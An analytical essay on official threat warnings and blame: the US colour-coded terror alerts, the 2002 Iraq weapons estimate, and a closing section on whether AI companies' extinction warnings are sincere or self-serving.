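John Ashcroft, the Attorney General, set the alert level at first. In February 2003 Bush gave the job to Tom Ridge, who headed the new Department of Homeland Security. *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, describes the procedure as officials explained it. The department's intelligence staff considered how credible, specific and imminent a threat was, whether other sources corroborated it, and how grave the consequences would be. If the threat seemed to cover the whole country, they advised Ridge to raise the level. He then consulted the Homeland Security Council, which included the President and the heads of the CIA and the FBI. If its members could not agree, the President decided.

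Officials told the auditors that the process was "inherently judgmental and subjective", and the department had not written its procedures down, so outsiders could not check whether it treated similar threats alike. The colour also did not show how likely an attack was, because Bush's directive defined risk as both the likelihood of an attack and its gravity. Orange could therefore mean a probable small attack or an improbable severe one.

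The five orange alerts lasted about 93 days in all. One coincided with the first anniversary of September 11, one with the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 and one with the Christmas holidays that year. The February 2003 alert had no obvious public cause, and it prompted Americans to buy duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their windows against a chemical or radiological attack.

Orange alerts were binding only on federal agencies, most of which said they already worked at a high level of security. States and cities decided for themselves how to respond, and much of their spending went on police overtime. For the two alerts of spring 2003, local governments in a single state reported costs ranging from $2,800 to $28 million. The US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending $69.5 million a week during the Iraq alert, but only 145 of its 1,185 members had responded, each using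 its own method of counting. GAO did not consider any of the totals reliable. One state reported costs of $3.7 million but could document only $1.3 million. Ridge (2009) recalls in his memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, that local officials used to ask him whether he realised that every orange alert put their budgets into deficit.

If the mayors' figure is roughly right, a 30-day alert cost cities about $300 million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would do $30 billion of damage and that an orange alert would stop one in ten attacks. If an attack were coming, the alert would save $3 billion on average, so it would be worth its cost only if the probability of an attack were above 10%. If the alert would stop half of attacks, the threshold would fall to 2%. The value of an alert therefore depended heavily on whether the police knew what to guard. States told GAO that they generally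 received no specific information about the threat, and many had first heard of the alerts from the news.

### What warnings did for Bush's ratings

The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver wrote in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election* (2004) that cynics saw the alerts as a way to "absolve the government of blame" if an attack came. An analyst gave RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, a more charitable version of the same point, saying that the security services had been criticized for their handling of intelligence before September 11 and now preferred to be as open as possible. The history of the alert level fits this explanation. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group, the government had changed the level seven times by early 2006, always between yellow and orange and never down to blue or green. An official who had lowered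 it that far just before an attack would have had to justify the decision.

The accusation that alerts served electoral ends rested at first on their timing. In 2005 the television presenter Keith Olbermann listed alerts that had come at convenient moments for the White House, and the political blogger Benen passed the list on. Olbermann allowed that some might be coincidences. If the White House was having a bad week half the time, about half of all alerts would fall in a bad week by chance.

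Robb Willer, then a doctoral student in sociology at Cornell University, tested whether the warnings raised Bush's approval. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) reports that he collected the warnings covered by the *Washington Post* between 1 February 2001 and 9 May 2004. He counted warnings of every kind, including those issued before the colours existed, rather than only the five orange alerts. He matched them with 131 Gallup polls. The Raw Prawn (2004), a blog that went through his results variable by variable, reports that he predicted each poll from the previous four polls and the number of warnings in each of the previous three weeks. He also controlled for September 11, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the capture of Saddam Hussein and the photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib.

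On average, a warning raised Bush's approval by 2.75 percentage points the following week. Warnings more than a week old had no detectable effect. Willer also reported a rise in approval of Bush's handling of the economy, but it was only marginally significant with all the controls, which did not include unemployment or any other economic measure.

Davis and Silver found no such gain. They had national and Michigan surveys under way during six alerts or similar warnings. After five of the six, more people said they were concerned about another attack. The average rise was about five points, and it disappeared within a week. Bush's approval did not go up, except after 17 March 2003, when he gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum and then went to war. The test had limited statistical power because few people answered in the days after each alert. With 200 answers, the usual margin of error is about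 7 points in either direction, so one survey could easily miss a rise of 2.75 points. Pooling the surveys helps, but not enough to rule out Willer's figure.

They also found that fear had stopped helping Bush by the spring of 2004. In Michigan, 59% of people who were not at all concerned about another attack approved of him, against 29% of those who were very concerned. But Mother Jones (2006) reported figures from a Columbia University study in which approval of Bush's handling of terrorism rose from 50% to 57% between June and July 2004, as television coverage of his comments on terrorism increased. That question was narrower, though, and two months chosen from several years are weak evidence. Ostrom, Kraitzman and colleagues (2017), in *Terror, War, and the Economy in George W. Bush's Approval Ratings*, offer a possible reason for the disagreement. They did not test alerts, but they found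 that terrorism affected Bush's ratings most when it was prominent in people's minds, and by 2004 more people were naming Iraq as the country's main problem.

Even if Willer's figure is right, it is weak evidence about motive. People may rally to a president after a warning whether it was sincere or cynical, so the rise is about equally probable either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A television station likewise gains viewers when its forecaster predicts a hurricane, and most hurricane forecasts are honest. Willer's result does counter the objection that Bush had nothing to gain. Critics who accuse the administration of cynicism still have to show that officials issued warnings they would not have issued without that gain.

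The Raw Prawn pointed out that the more damaging study would use the polls to predict the warnings, rather than the reverse. Whitaker's 2012 doctoral dissertation, *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, did something close to this for the two and a half years after September 11. Whitaker found that warnings were more common when Bush's approval was lower and that news coverage of the administration tended to improve after them, and he concluded that strategy had influenced their timing. This is better evidence of motive than Willer's, but fear of blame could produce the same pattern. News that the government had missed signs of the September 11 plot would have hurt Bush's ratings and also made officials more anxious to warn. Moreover, in Whitaker's own experiments, people's reactions to news of terrorist threats were unrelated to their approval of the President.

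A week-long rise in presidential approval has little political value unless an election falls within that week. The September 2002 alert ended six weeks before the midterm elections, and the last of the five ended almost ten months before the presidential election. Building support for invading Iraq is a more plausible motive, since the February 2003 alert came about six weeks before the war, but no document connects the two. Fear of failing to warn of an attack better explains these five alerts. It is impossible to tell how much officials feared for the public and how much for their own reputations, because they never stated the probability they were acting on.

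### The financial centres, August 2004

The alert of 1 August 2004 is much better documented. Pakistani authorities had arrested Mohammed Naeem Noor Khan, a computer expert for al Qaeda, and seized laptops and discs from a safe house. The discs held more than 500 photographs, with notes on how to attack the New York Stock Exchange, the Citigroup building, the headquarters of Prudential in Newark, and the World Bank and International Monetary Fund in Washington. Ridge raised the level to orange for the financial industry in those areas and, as PBS (2004) reported, left the rest of the country at yellow. It was the first time the government had raised the level for a single industry. By the reasoning about police overtime, this kind of alert should have had the lowest threshold, since it cost less and identified the buildings police should watch.

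The Department of Homeland Security's *Remarks for Secretary Tom Ridge Threat Level Statement* (2004) called the information "new and unusually specific". It was specific, but two days later the public learned that most of it was three years old. The Daily Star's *US defends 'three year-old' terror alert* (2004) reports that Ridge acknowledged this but said that some of the intelligence dated from January and that the threat was still real. A senior law enforcement official told the *Washington Post*, in a report carried by the Mail & Guardian's *US 'intelligence' is three years old* (2004), "There is nothing right now that we're hearing that is new". Other unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that fresh intelligence had pointed to an attack in August or September, according to Democracy Now!'s *Ridge Denies Politics Influenced Terror Alert* (2004).

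Ridge writes in his memoir that his staff knew the age of the material before the announcement and expected critics to call it stale. They thought its age hardly mattered, because al Qaeda had spent years preparing the September 11 attacks. That is a good argument, and he could have made it on the first day. The word "new" referred to the discovery of the material, and listeners could not tell that the surveillance itself was old. The announcement made the evidence sound stronger than it was, though nothing on record shows that Ridge meant to mislead.

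There is direct evidence that the White House tried to benefit politically from the alert. The Democrats had nominated John Kerry a few days earlier. Minutes before Ridge went on television, the White House asked him to add a passage crediting the information to "the president's leadership in the war against terror". He disliked the passage but thought it harmless and read it out. He later called this one of his few regrets in office and accepted that the criticism was justified. According to the same account, however, the request came after officials had settled on the alert, and the discs were real. *Election terrors* (2004), a magazine editorial that accused the administration of playing politics, conceded that incompetence might explain the episode as well as dishonesty.

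### The weekend before the election

Ridge's department had already clashed with Ashcroft that spring. On 26 May 2004 Ridge told reporters that he saw no reason to raise the alert level. Later that day Ashcroft announced that al Qaeda was almost ready to attack the United States. (Ridge's memoir places this in 2003, but Davis and Silver's dates show that it was 2004.) Ridge's intelligence staff thought Ashcroft's claim overstated, and Bush told Ridge bluntly that he had undermined a colleague. The level stayed at yellow. Davis and Silver note that nearly a month later the FBI had not begun the interviews it had said it would conduct to find the plotters, which is odd if it expected an imminent attack.

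On Friday 29 October, four days before the election, the Arabic television network Al Jazeera broadcast a new taped message from Osama bin Laden. Bush led Kerry in the polls by two or three points at most. In a secure videoconference the next morning, Ashcroft strongly urged a higher alert level, and Donald Rumsfeld, the Defense Secretary, supported him. Ridge and his staff saw no reason to raise the level except the tape, and bin Laden and his deputy had issued nearly twenty tapes since September 11. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, also opposed the change. Ridge writes that he wondered, "Is this about security or politics?"

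The meeting ended without agreement. Ridge's head of public affairs then reached Dan Bartlett, the White House communications chief, aboard the President's plane, and told him the department thought raising the alert level was "a terrible thing to do". The administration had dropped the idea by the next day.

When Ridge's memoir came out in 2009, the publisher's publicity said that colleagues had pressured him to raise the alert level. Frances Townsend, Bush's former homeland security adviser, told reporters that politics had never played a role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush's homeland security secretary speaks out on terror alerts*. Ridge himself backed away from the claim, saying in ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level* that he was not second-guessing his colleagues and had not meant to suggest that they were playing politics. A Washington Times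 editorial (2009) argued that Ashcroft and Rumsfeld had simply feared an attack around the 2004 election. They had some reason to, since terrorists had bombed trains in Madrid three days before Spain's election that March.

Ridge was a Republican who had served in Bush's cabinet, so telling the story went partly against his own interest, though it also made his department look good and helped to sell a book. He mostly reports who said what, and his colleagues' denials concern the motive. He only suspects that motive, and his memoir supports the suspicion by pointing out that Bush's approval had risen after earlier alerts. Willer's figures cannot show that the alerts were meant to raise it.

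Still, this was the only time a one-week rise in approval would have covered election day. If the White House had been set on using the alert to win votes, Bush could have settled the disagreement himself, as the rules allowed, but he did not. Ridge's staff had also warned Bartlett, however, that the press would accuse the administration of politicising security, which might have lost Bush more votes than the alert won him. Either an honest or a calculating White House might therefore have dropped the plan.

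Fear of blame probably divided the cabinet too. Ridge's department took the complaints from governors and mayors after every false alarm, and it had just been through the August controversy. Ashcroft and Rumsfeld faced little of that criticism, but an election-day attack without a raised alert would have been a disaster for them. Ridge says his department was usually the least inclined to raise the level, as one would expect if each official's threshold for warning depended on the blame he personally faced.

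### Why the government gave up the colours

A national alert in the United States has to persuade people, because the federal government cannot order cities or companies to pay for extra guards. Shapiro and Cohen (2007) argue in *Color Bind* that the government could have persuaded them either by sharing its information or by earning enough trust that people would act on its word. The colour system did neither. Its designers had assumed that the public would trust the country's leaders, and when more people came to see the alerts as political, rightly or not, the system had no way to regain their trust.

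In 2009 Janet Napolitano, President Obama's Homeland Security Secretary, ordered a review of the colour-coded alert system. Her task force, whose report appears on the website Security Debrief, found indifference to the system at best and a "disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, but its members disagreed about whether to keep the colours. By November 2010 the department intended to drop them, according to *The Current Threat Level* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2010). The paper's publisher, the conservative Heritage Foundation, had been asking for reform since 2004.

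The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded alerts in April 2011. Each new alert was to describe a particular threat and expire on a set date, so that officials would no longer have to risk announcing that a danger had passed. Grossman's Stanford thesis, *The Problem of Warning* (2015), reported that the system had issued no alerts in its first four years, a period that included the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013.

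## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its programme to make nuclear ones. Congress voted that month to let President George W. Bush use force, the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and searchers then found no such weapons. The analysts had reason to fear repeating recent failures, and the officials they served wanted a war. Both pressures pushed towards the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

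### What the agencies claimed and what inspectors found

In September 2002, during the debate about war, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons. According to the committee's 2004 inquiry, in the chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies had never written an NIE devoted to that subject and had not made a thorough joint assessment since December 2000. They delivered this one by 1 October.

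The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) contains the estimate's main findings. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They thought it had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, although they admitted having "little specific information" about the stockpile. Most agencies thought that Iraq had started rebuilding its nuclear programme around December 1998, when United Nations inspectors left. They expected, with moderate confidence, that it would have a bomb by 2007 to 2009. They thought it might build one within several months to a year if it obtained weapons-grade material abroad.

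Three agencies dissented, each claiming less than the majority. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought the evidence too weak to show a full nuclear programme and declined to predict a date for a bomb. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was reviving the programme but doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for it. The Air Force, which had expected more Soviet missiles than anyone else in 1960, doubted that Iraq was building small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, though no agency disputed that Iraq had such agents.

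UN inspectors returned in November 2002. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) reports that by 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear inspections, had visited 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme. Chemical and biological weapons are easier to hide, so doubt about them lasted until after the invasion. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the American search, said of the weapons, "I don't think they existed".

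### The miss that analysts remembered

Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a nuclear programme more advanced than American analysts had realised. Pollack, in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, recalls the mistake from his early years as a CIA analyst of the Persian Gulf. In September 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cited this mistake to argue against those who thought an Iraqi bomb was years away. He told a House committee that the best estimates before the Gulf War had put Iraq at least five to seven years from a weapon, and that the experts had been "flat wrong".

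Kaufmann thinks the experts had been roughly right. The IAEA concluded after the Gulf War that Iraq had been at least eighteen months, and probably four to five years, from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Iraqi engineers had completed 8 of the 90 separators for their first large enrichment plant, and 1 of the 120 centrifuges for a pilot plant that would have used a different method. If he is right, the experts' error was smaller than people remembered. But analysts fear blame for what others think they got wrong, and those who heard Rumsfeld ridicule their predecessors' caution had good reason to be less cautious themselves. Officials who wanted a war used the analysts' fear of underestimating Iraq to push them, so interest and fear were not independent motives.

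In the estimate, the agencies wrote that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, and pointed to what the 1991 Gulf War had revealed about Iraqi concealment. They had high confidence that they were not detecting parts of the weapons programmes. If analysts reason this way, a search that finds nothing hardly changes their minds, as happened with the missing Soviet missile sites in 1960.

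The intelligence agencies had more recently missed the September 11 plot, and a congressional inquiry into that failure opened its public hearings the same month the senators asked for the Iraq estimate. Any analyst who wrongly called Iraq harmless could expect a similar inquiry.

Yet fear of a miss doesn't fully explain what the agencies wrote. An analyst who wants protection from blame can put a warning on record without claiming to know, by writing that Iraq may have anthrax. The agencies instead told Congress with high confidence that Iraq had the weapons. They may have been overconfident, like the national security officials Friedman studied. They may also have persuaded themselves that the threat they were afraid to miss was real, or been influenced by officials who wanted a war.

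### How officials argued for war

Kaufmann argues that Bush and his senior officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein from early 2001 and began a public campaign for war in the summer of 2002. His definition of threat inflation is close to Thrall and Cramer's, and he adds three signs of it: double standards in judging evidence, circular arguments, and worst-case claims about several largely unrelated questions. The last sign cannot distinguish interested alarms from fearful ones, since an analyst who fears missing a threat will also assume the worst about everything.

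Before 2002 the debate was mostly about whether the United States could keep Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. Kaufmann says the administration won by changing the question to whether Saddam could be deterred from attacking Americans. He borrows from the political theorist William Riker, who showed how a minority can become a majority by making a second issue the decisive one. Suppose 60 legislators in 100 prefer containment and 40 prefer an invasion. If the question becomes how to prevent a direct attack on the United States, and 25 of the 60 think that is worth a war, invasion wins 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about containment.

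Opinion polls moved as this account would predict. Support for an invasion fell from 74% in November 2001 to about 50% in August 2002, when the campaign was starting, and reached 66% in March 2003. Support for invading without the UN or allies rose from 20% in June 2002 to 55%. The polls cannot show how much of the rise the campaign caused, because people often rally to their government as a war approaches.

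Some of the alarm came from people with no obvious stake in it. Pollack had written in 1999 that there was no better alternative to containment. In 2002 he published a book arguing that Saddam was too reckless to deter, and at least ten members of Congress cited it in explaining their support for war. Kaufmann examines the seven decisions Pollack used as evidence and finds none convincing. For example, Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 after American officials had indicated that the United States had no obligation to defend it, so the invasion does not show that he would have ignored a clear threat.

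The best evidence that officials knowingly overstated the danger concerns terrorism. In September 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney cited a report that Mohammed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague, and called it "credible". The FBI and the CIA had been telling the administration for months that the report was unfounded. In January 2003 Bush asked Americans to imagine the hijackers "armed by Saddam Hussein", which linked Iraq to the attacks without claiming that it had taken part. He probably avoided the direct claim because he knew the evidence didn't support it.

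Officials may still have believed the danger was real. Pollack told the journalist Seymour Hersh that they thought the intelligence bureaucracy was deliberately keeping information from them. Officials who believed this could have ignored the CIA's objections in good faith. One unnamed official told ABC News that the administration had not lied about Iraqi weapons and that "it was just a matter of emphasis". The record supports the charge that officials chose evidence for its effect on the public, but it does not show that they thought Iraq had no weapons.

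*Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay by the political scientist Joshua Rovner for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, quotes similar evidence from Britain. While working on the government's public dossier, a member of the prime minister's communications staff wrote that the more the government could advertise that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence, the better. He was trying to make the claims sound better supported than they were, though he may well have believed them.

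### The aluminium tubes in secret and in public

Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and called Iraq's purchasing "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, whose technical experts knew the equipment, concluded in the secret estimate that the tubes were probably for something else. INR thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It pointed out that Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested the tubes in a way that did not suggest centrifuges and had made little effort to hide the purchases.

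On 4 October, three days after the agencies completed the estimate, the CIA's director published an unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). It stated that "all intelligence experts agree" that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons and that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium. It added that most specialists thought the tubes were meant for enrichment but that some disagreed. These statements were defensible, since INR did believe that Saddam still wanted a bomb, but the public version left out which agencies had dissented and why.

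Leaving out the names made a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who knows the majority's view thinks it 70% likely that the tubes are for centrifuges. Some specialist will disagree with almost any judgment, so an anonymous dissent might occur 80% of the time if the tubes were for centrifuges and 95% of the time if they were for rockets. Learning of it should lower the reader's estimate only to about 66%. The government's own centrifuge experts might reject the centrifuge explanation 10% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. Learning that they had dissented should lower the estimate to 25%. (The probability that the tubes are for centrifuges and the experts dissent is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, the probability that they are for rockets and the experts dissent is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 0.07 is a quarter of the total.)

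Officials had already been less careful than the CIA. On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The IAEA later judged it "highly unlikely" that Iraq could have used them in centrifuges.

Kaufmann counts forty caveats and dissents that the administration kept secret until July 2003. An appendix to an Australian parliamentary report, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, underlines each passage missing from the public text. In the secret version, the agencies wrote "we judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's programmes and admitted that they lacked specific information on many of them. The public version says that "Baghdad hides large portions". Kaufmann blames the White House for such changes, but the CIA's director published the public version.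 According to the Senate committee's chapter on the *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the agencies also meant it to satisfy congressional requests for an unclassified version of the estimate.

### Weapons and al-Qaeda compared

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, reviewed the official inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) and discussed the case again in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011). He made the best-known argument against blaming political pressure for the estimate. He compared the agencies' judgments about weapons with their judgments about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda, which they made for the same officials in the same months. If pressure had produced the errors about weapons, it should have produced errors about al-Qaeda too, because officials wanted those links at least as badly. But the CIA largely refused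 to find them. On this view, analysts were too alarmed about weapons because they remembered having underestimated Iraq before.

There is good evidence that officials pressed for a link between Iraq and terrorism and that the CIA resisted. In August 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, then Rumsfeld's deputy, pressed two FBI agents to admit that they could not prove Atta had not been in Prague. He also repeatedly pressed CIA and military intelligence analysts to endorse a book that blamed Saddam for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The press report *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq* describes repeated requests for material on a connection that analysts had already discounted. But the CIA told the Senate in October 2002 that Saddam was unlikely to give weapons to terrorists, and its director, George Tenet, would not say that Iraq controlled a militant leader whom the administration presented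 as Iraq's link to al-Qaeda.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. Iraq had made and hidden chemical and biological weapons before. Osama bin Laden had denounced Saddam's regime for years, and a captured al-Qaeda planner told interrogators that the group's leaders had considered working with Saddam and decided against it. Even an analyst who felt neither fear nor pressure would therefore have thought the weapons more likely than the alliance. Pressure may also have the most effect when evidence is ambiguous, and the evidence about weapons was much more ambiguous than the evidence about an alliance.

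The record of pressure is also likely to be lopsided, because analysts who resist get repeated questions and complain about them, while those who already agree with officials have nothing to report. There may be more stories of pressure over al-Qaeda than over weapons partly because analysts resisted more on al-Qaeda.

September 11 is a further problem for Jervis's explanation. The agencies' worst recent miss was about al-Qaeda, so if fear of another miss had been enough to raise an estimate, analysts should also have exaggerated Iraq's ties to the group. They did not, perhaps because they had not missed any Iraqi part in the attacks. Fear of blame therefore seems to have raised estimates only where analysts remembered a mistake about the same question, or where the evidence allowed a higher estimate.

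Paul Pillar, who coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, wrote in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that their work, taken as a whole, implied avoiding war or preparing for "a messy aftermath". The administration was predicting a short and cheap occupation.

| Question | What officials told the public | What the agencies judged | What happened |
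|---|---|---|---|
| Did Iraq have chemical and biological weapons? | Yes, in large stocks | Yes, with high confidence | Searchers found none |
| Was Iraq working with al-Qaeda? | Yes | No alliance | No evidence of one emerged |
| Would the occupation be hard? | No | Yes | A long insurgency followed |

The agencies contradicted the administration on two of the three questions, so they were not simply telling officials what they wanted to hear. This supports Jervis only modestly, because the agencies risked little by warning about the occupation while officials were ignoring the subject. Expressing doubt about Iraq's weapons would have meant disputing the main argument for the war.

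### Whether pressure changed the estimate

The Senate committee in 2004, and in 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found no analysts who had changed their judgments under pressure. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, told Defense Media Network that a search for politicisation in the estimate had turned up no real evidence. (To politicise intelligence is to shape it to suit a policy.)

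Pillar thinks the inquiries asked the wrong question. At a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of his article, he said they in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and the analysts naturally said no. He said analysts knew well before the invasion that war was coming and which findings would please the White House, and so felt "a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction". The Silberman–Robb commission itself found that drafts that agreed with the administration's policy passed through review more easily. Pillar attributed this to managers' wish to avoid giving officials unwelcome news.

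A selection effect like this could tilt an estimate without anyone changing a judgment. Suppose analysts write equal numbers of alarming and reassuring drafts, and managers pass 90% of the alarming ones but only 50% of the reassuring ones. About 64% of the drafts that officials read (90 of every 140) will then be alarming, even if no analyst has given in to pressure.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* argued that Pillar's account showed politicisation by the intelligence community, not by the administration. A hostile reply, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paul Pillar on Iraq* (2006), mocked him for implying that he could have set the White House straight if it had asked. Pillar had an interest in moving blame away from the agencies, since he had been responsible for their work on Iraq. But he also conceded that without politicisation the weapons judgments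 would probably have been more carefully worded but not fundamentally different. That concession deserves extra weight because it weakens his own charge. He also acknowledged that the Clinton administration and most Western intelligence services had held the same mistaken belief, and several of the Western governments opposed the war.

Kaufmann argues that officials distorted the intelligence mainly after they received it. He says the errors did not come from the agencies, which cannot be right, because the agencies were wrong about chemical and biological weapons and had stated their judgments with high confidence. He also says analysts were coerced, citing dozens of mostly anonymous complaints reported in the press. He published in the summer of 2004, about when the Senate committee reported. Analysts may have been more candid with reporters than with investigators, but the complaints concern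 al-Qaeda as well as weapons, and they show less about whether anyone changed the estimate.

Rovner's argument, which rests on timing, is the most serious challenge to Jervis's. Until the middle of 2002, he writes, analysts suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons but were open about how little they knew. No earlier estimate had put the chemical stockpile above 100 tons. The new upper limit of 500 tons was based on the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War, not on new information. The agencies also stated flatly for the first time that Iraq had biological weapons. The memory of 1991 cannot by itself explain a change that came in 2002, because it had been there all along, while the campaign for war began that summer.

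The September 11 inquiry began in the same year, however, so fear of blame may have grown along with pressure. The agencies also had to jointly answer the whole question within weeks, for a Congress about to vote. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, compared the estimates with the inspectors' findings and concluded in *Intelligence Failures* (2004) that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

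The agencies also failed to reconsider when the inspectors began finding nothing. Rovner thinks publishing the estimate had made it embarrassing to back down. He describes how Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's head of European operations, spent months pursuing Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, whom French intelligence had recruited. Through intermediaries, Sabri reported that Iraq had no mobile biological laboratories and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude bomb, even with imported material. The estimate had put this at several months to a year. When one of Drumheller's officers asked for a meeting at headquarters, someone told him, "It's time you learn it's not about intelligence anymore". The remark is good evidence that at least one person at the CIA thought the decision for war had made the facts irrelevant, but it came after the agencies had written the estimate.

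## AI developers' warnings about their own products

Some of the gravest warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from the companies that build it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act on human values, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*).

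AI companies make and sell the technology they warn about, whereas the Air Force in 1960 benefited from the Soviet missile threat without building the missiles. The companies' critics think this explains the warnings. Satellites eventually showed how many missiles the Soviets had, but nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction, so much of the argument has been about the forecasters' motives.

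### What the critics allege

A company that says its product could end the world also tells customers that the product is powerful. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded an online AI school, told an audience in New Delhi on 22 October 2026 that talk of the end of the world had been "great PR" for AI businesses, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks the warnings help to sell the technology, "intentional or not", because people who believe AI could destroy civilisation will trust it with their office email, though he does not accuse anyone of lying.

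Ng also thinks that alarm attracts investors, who take a claim of world-ending power as a sign that the technology is valuable. The timing of Anthropic's warnings fits this theory but doesn't prove it. On 1 June 2026 the company confidentially submitted draft papers for a public share sale. Days later it published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), which added that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". Amodei's essay urging the whole industry to slow down followed on 12 September, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of stock-market debuts. But Amodei had been issuing such warnings for years, so some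 were bound to fall in those months, just as some terrorism alerts were bound to fall in President Bush's bad weeks.

The accusation politicians make most often is regulatory capture. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A fixed compliance cost could favour large developers. If a safety rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $33 billion in revenue would lose 0.03% of it, and a company with $20 million would lose half.

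A month later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the same accusation about open models, which developers publish so that anyone can run and modify them. Anthropic had just announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack in which hackers used Claude to do most of the work. When a senator expressed concern, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and who were using "dubious studies" to get open models banned (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Ng agrees that companies with billions invested in their models would like governments to block free ones.

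Other critics think warnings about distant dangers draw attention away from present ones. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wrote that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology already in use. The linguist Emily Bender complained that journalists treat people in the industry as the only experts. An essay in the British magazine Prospect includes both criticisms and lists job losses, stolen intellectual property and the power of the technology companies among the present harms. This criticism concerns the warnings' effect and could be right even if every warner is sincere. But the effect is uncertain. After Coxon's resignation, members of Congress called for new AI rules, which could also cover present harms.

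Most of these critics have interests of their own. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, which does well when start-ups can enter a market cheaply, and he was defending a policy of light regulation. LeCun's employer gave its main models away, so limits on open models would have hurt it. Ng also co-founded Coursera, which sells courses in AI among other subjects. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called extinction warnings "cheap" and "made up" on the day Ng spoke. Nvidia makes the chips that companies use to train AI, so it would lose sales in a slowdown. It also stands to gain from Anthropic's success, as one of six companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hall, Stilgoe and Bender have no comparable business to protect. Interested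 critics can still be right, as the Army and Navy were with their low missile estimates.

The accusations are also hard to reconcile. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that Amodei was turning the public against AI. Baker worried that this hostility was making business difficult for AI companies, and it had already fed opposition to the data centres they need. Sacks maintained that the warnings were a strategy for gaining an advantage. Both could be right if Anthropic expected to gain more from regulation than it lost in public support, or if the warnings impressed the businesses that buy Claude while frightening voters. But if Baker's complaint is accurate, the warnings did the industry some harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the AI companies in September as "in full panic" about their unpopularity.

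### Amodei's reply on regulation

Amodei answered Baker and Sacks on X on 15 August. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) gives the fullest account. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks replied that any agency for approving AI models would create long queues and handicap the United States against China.

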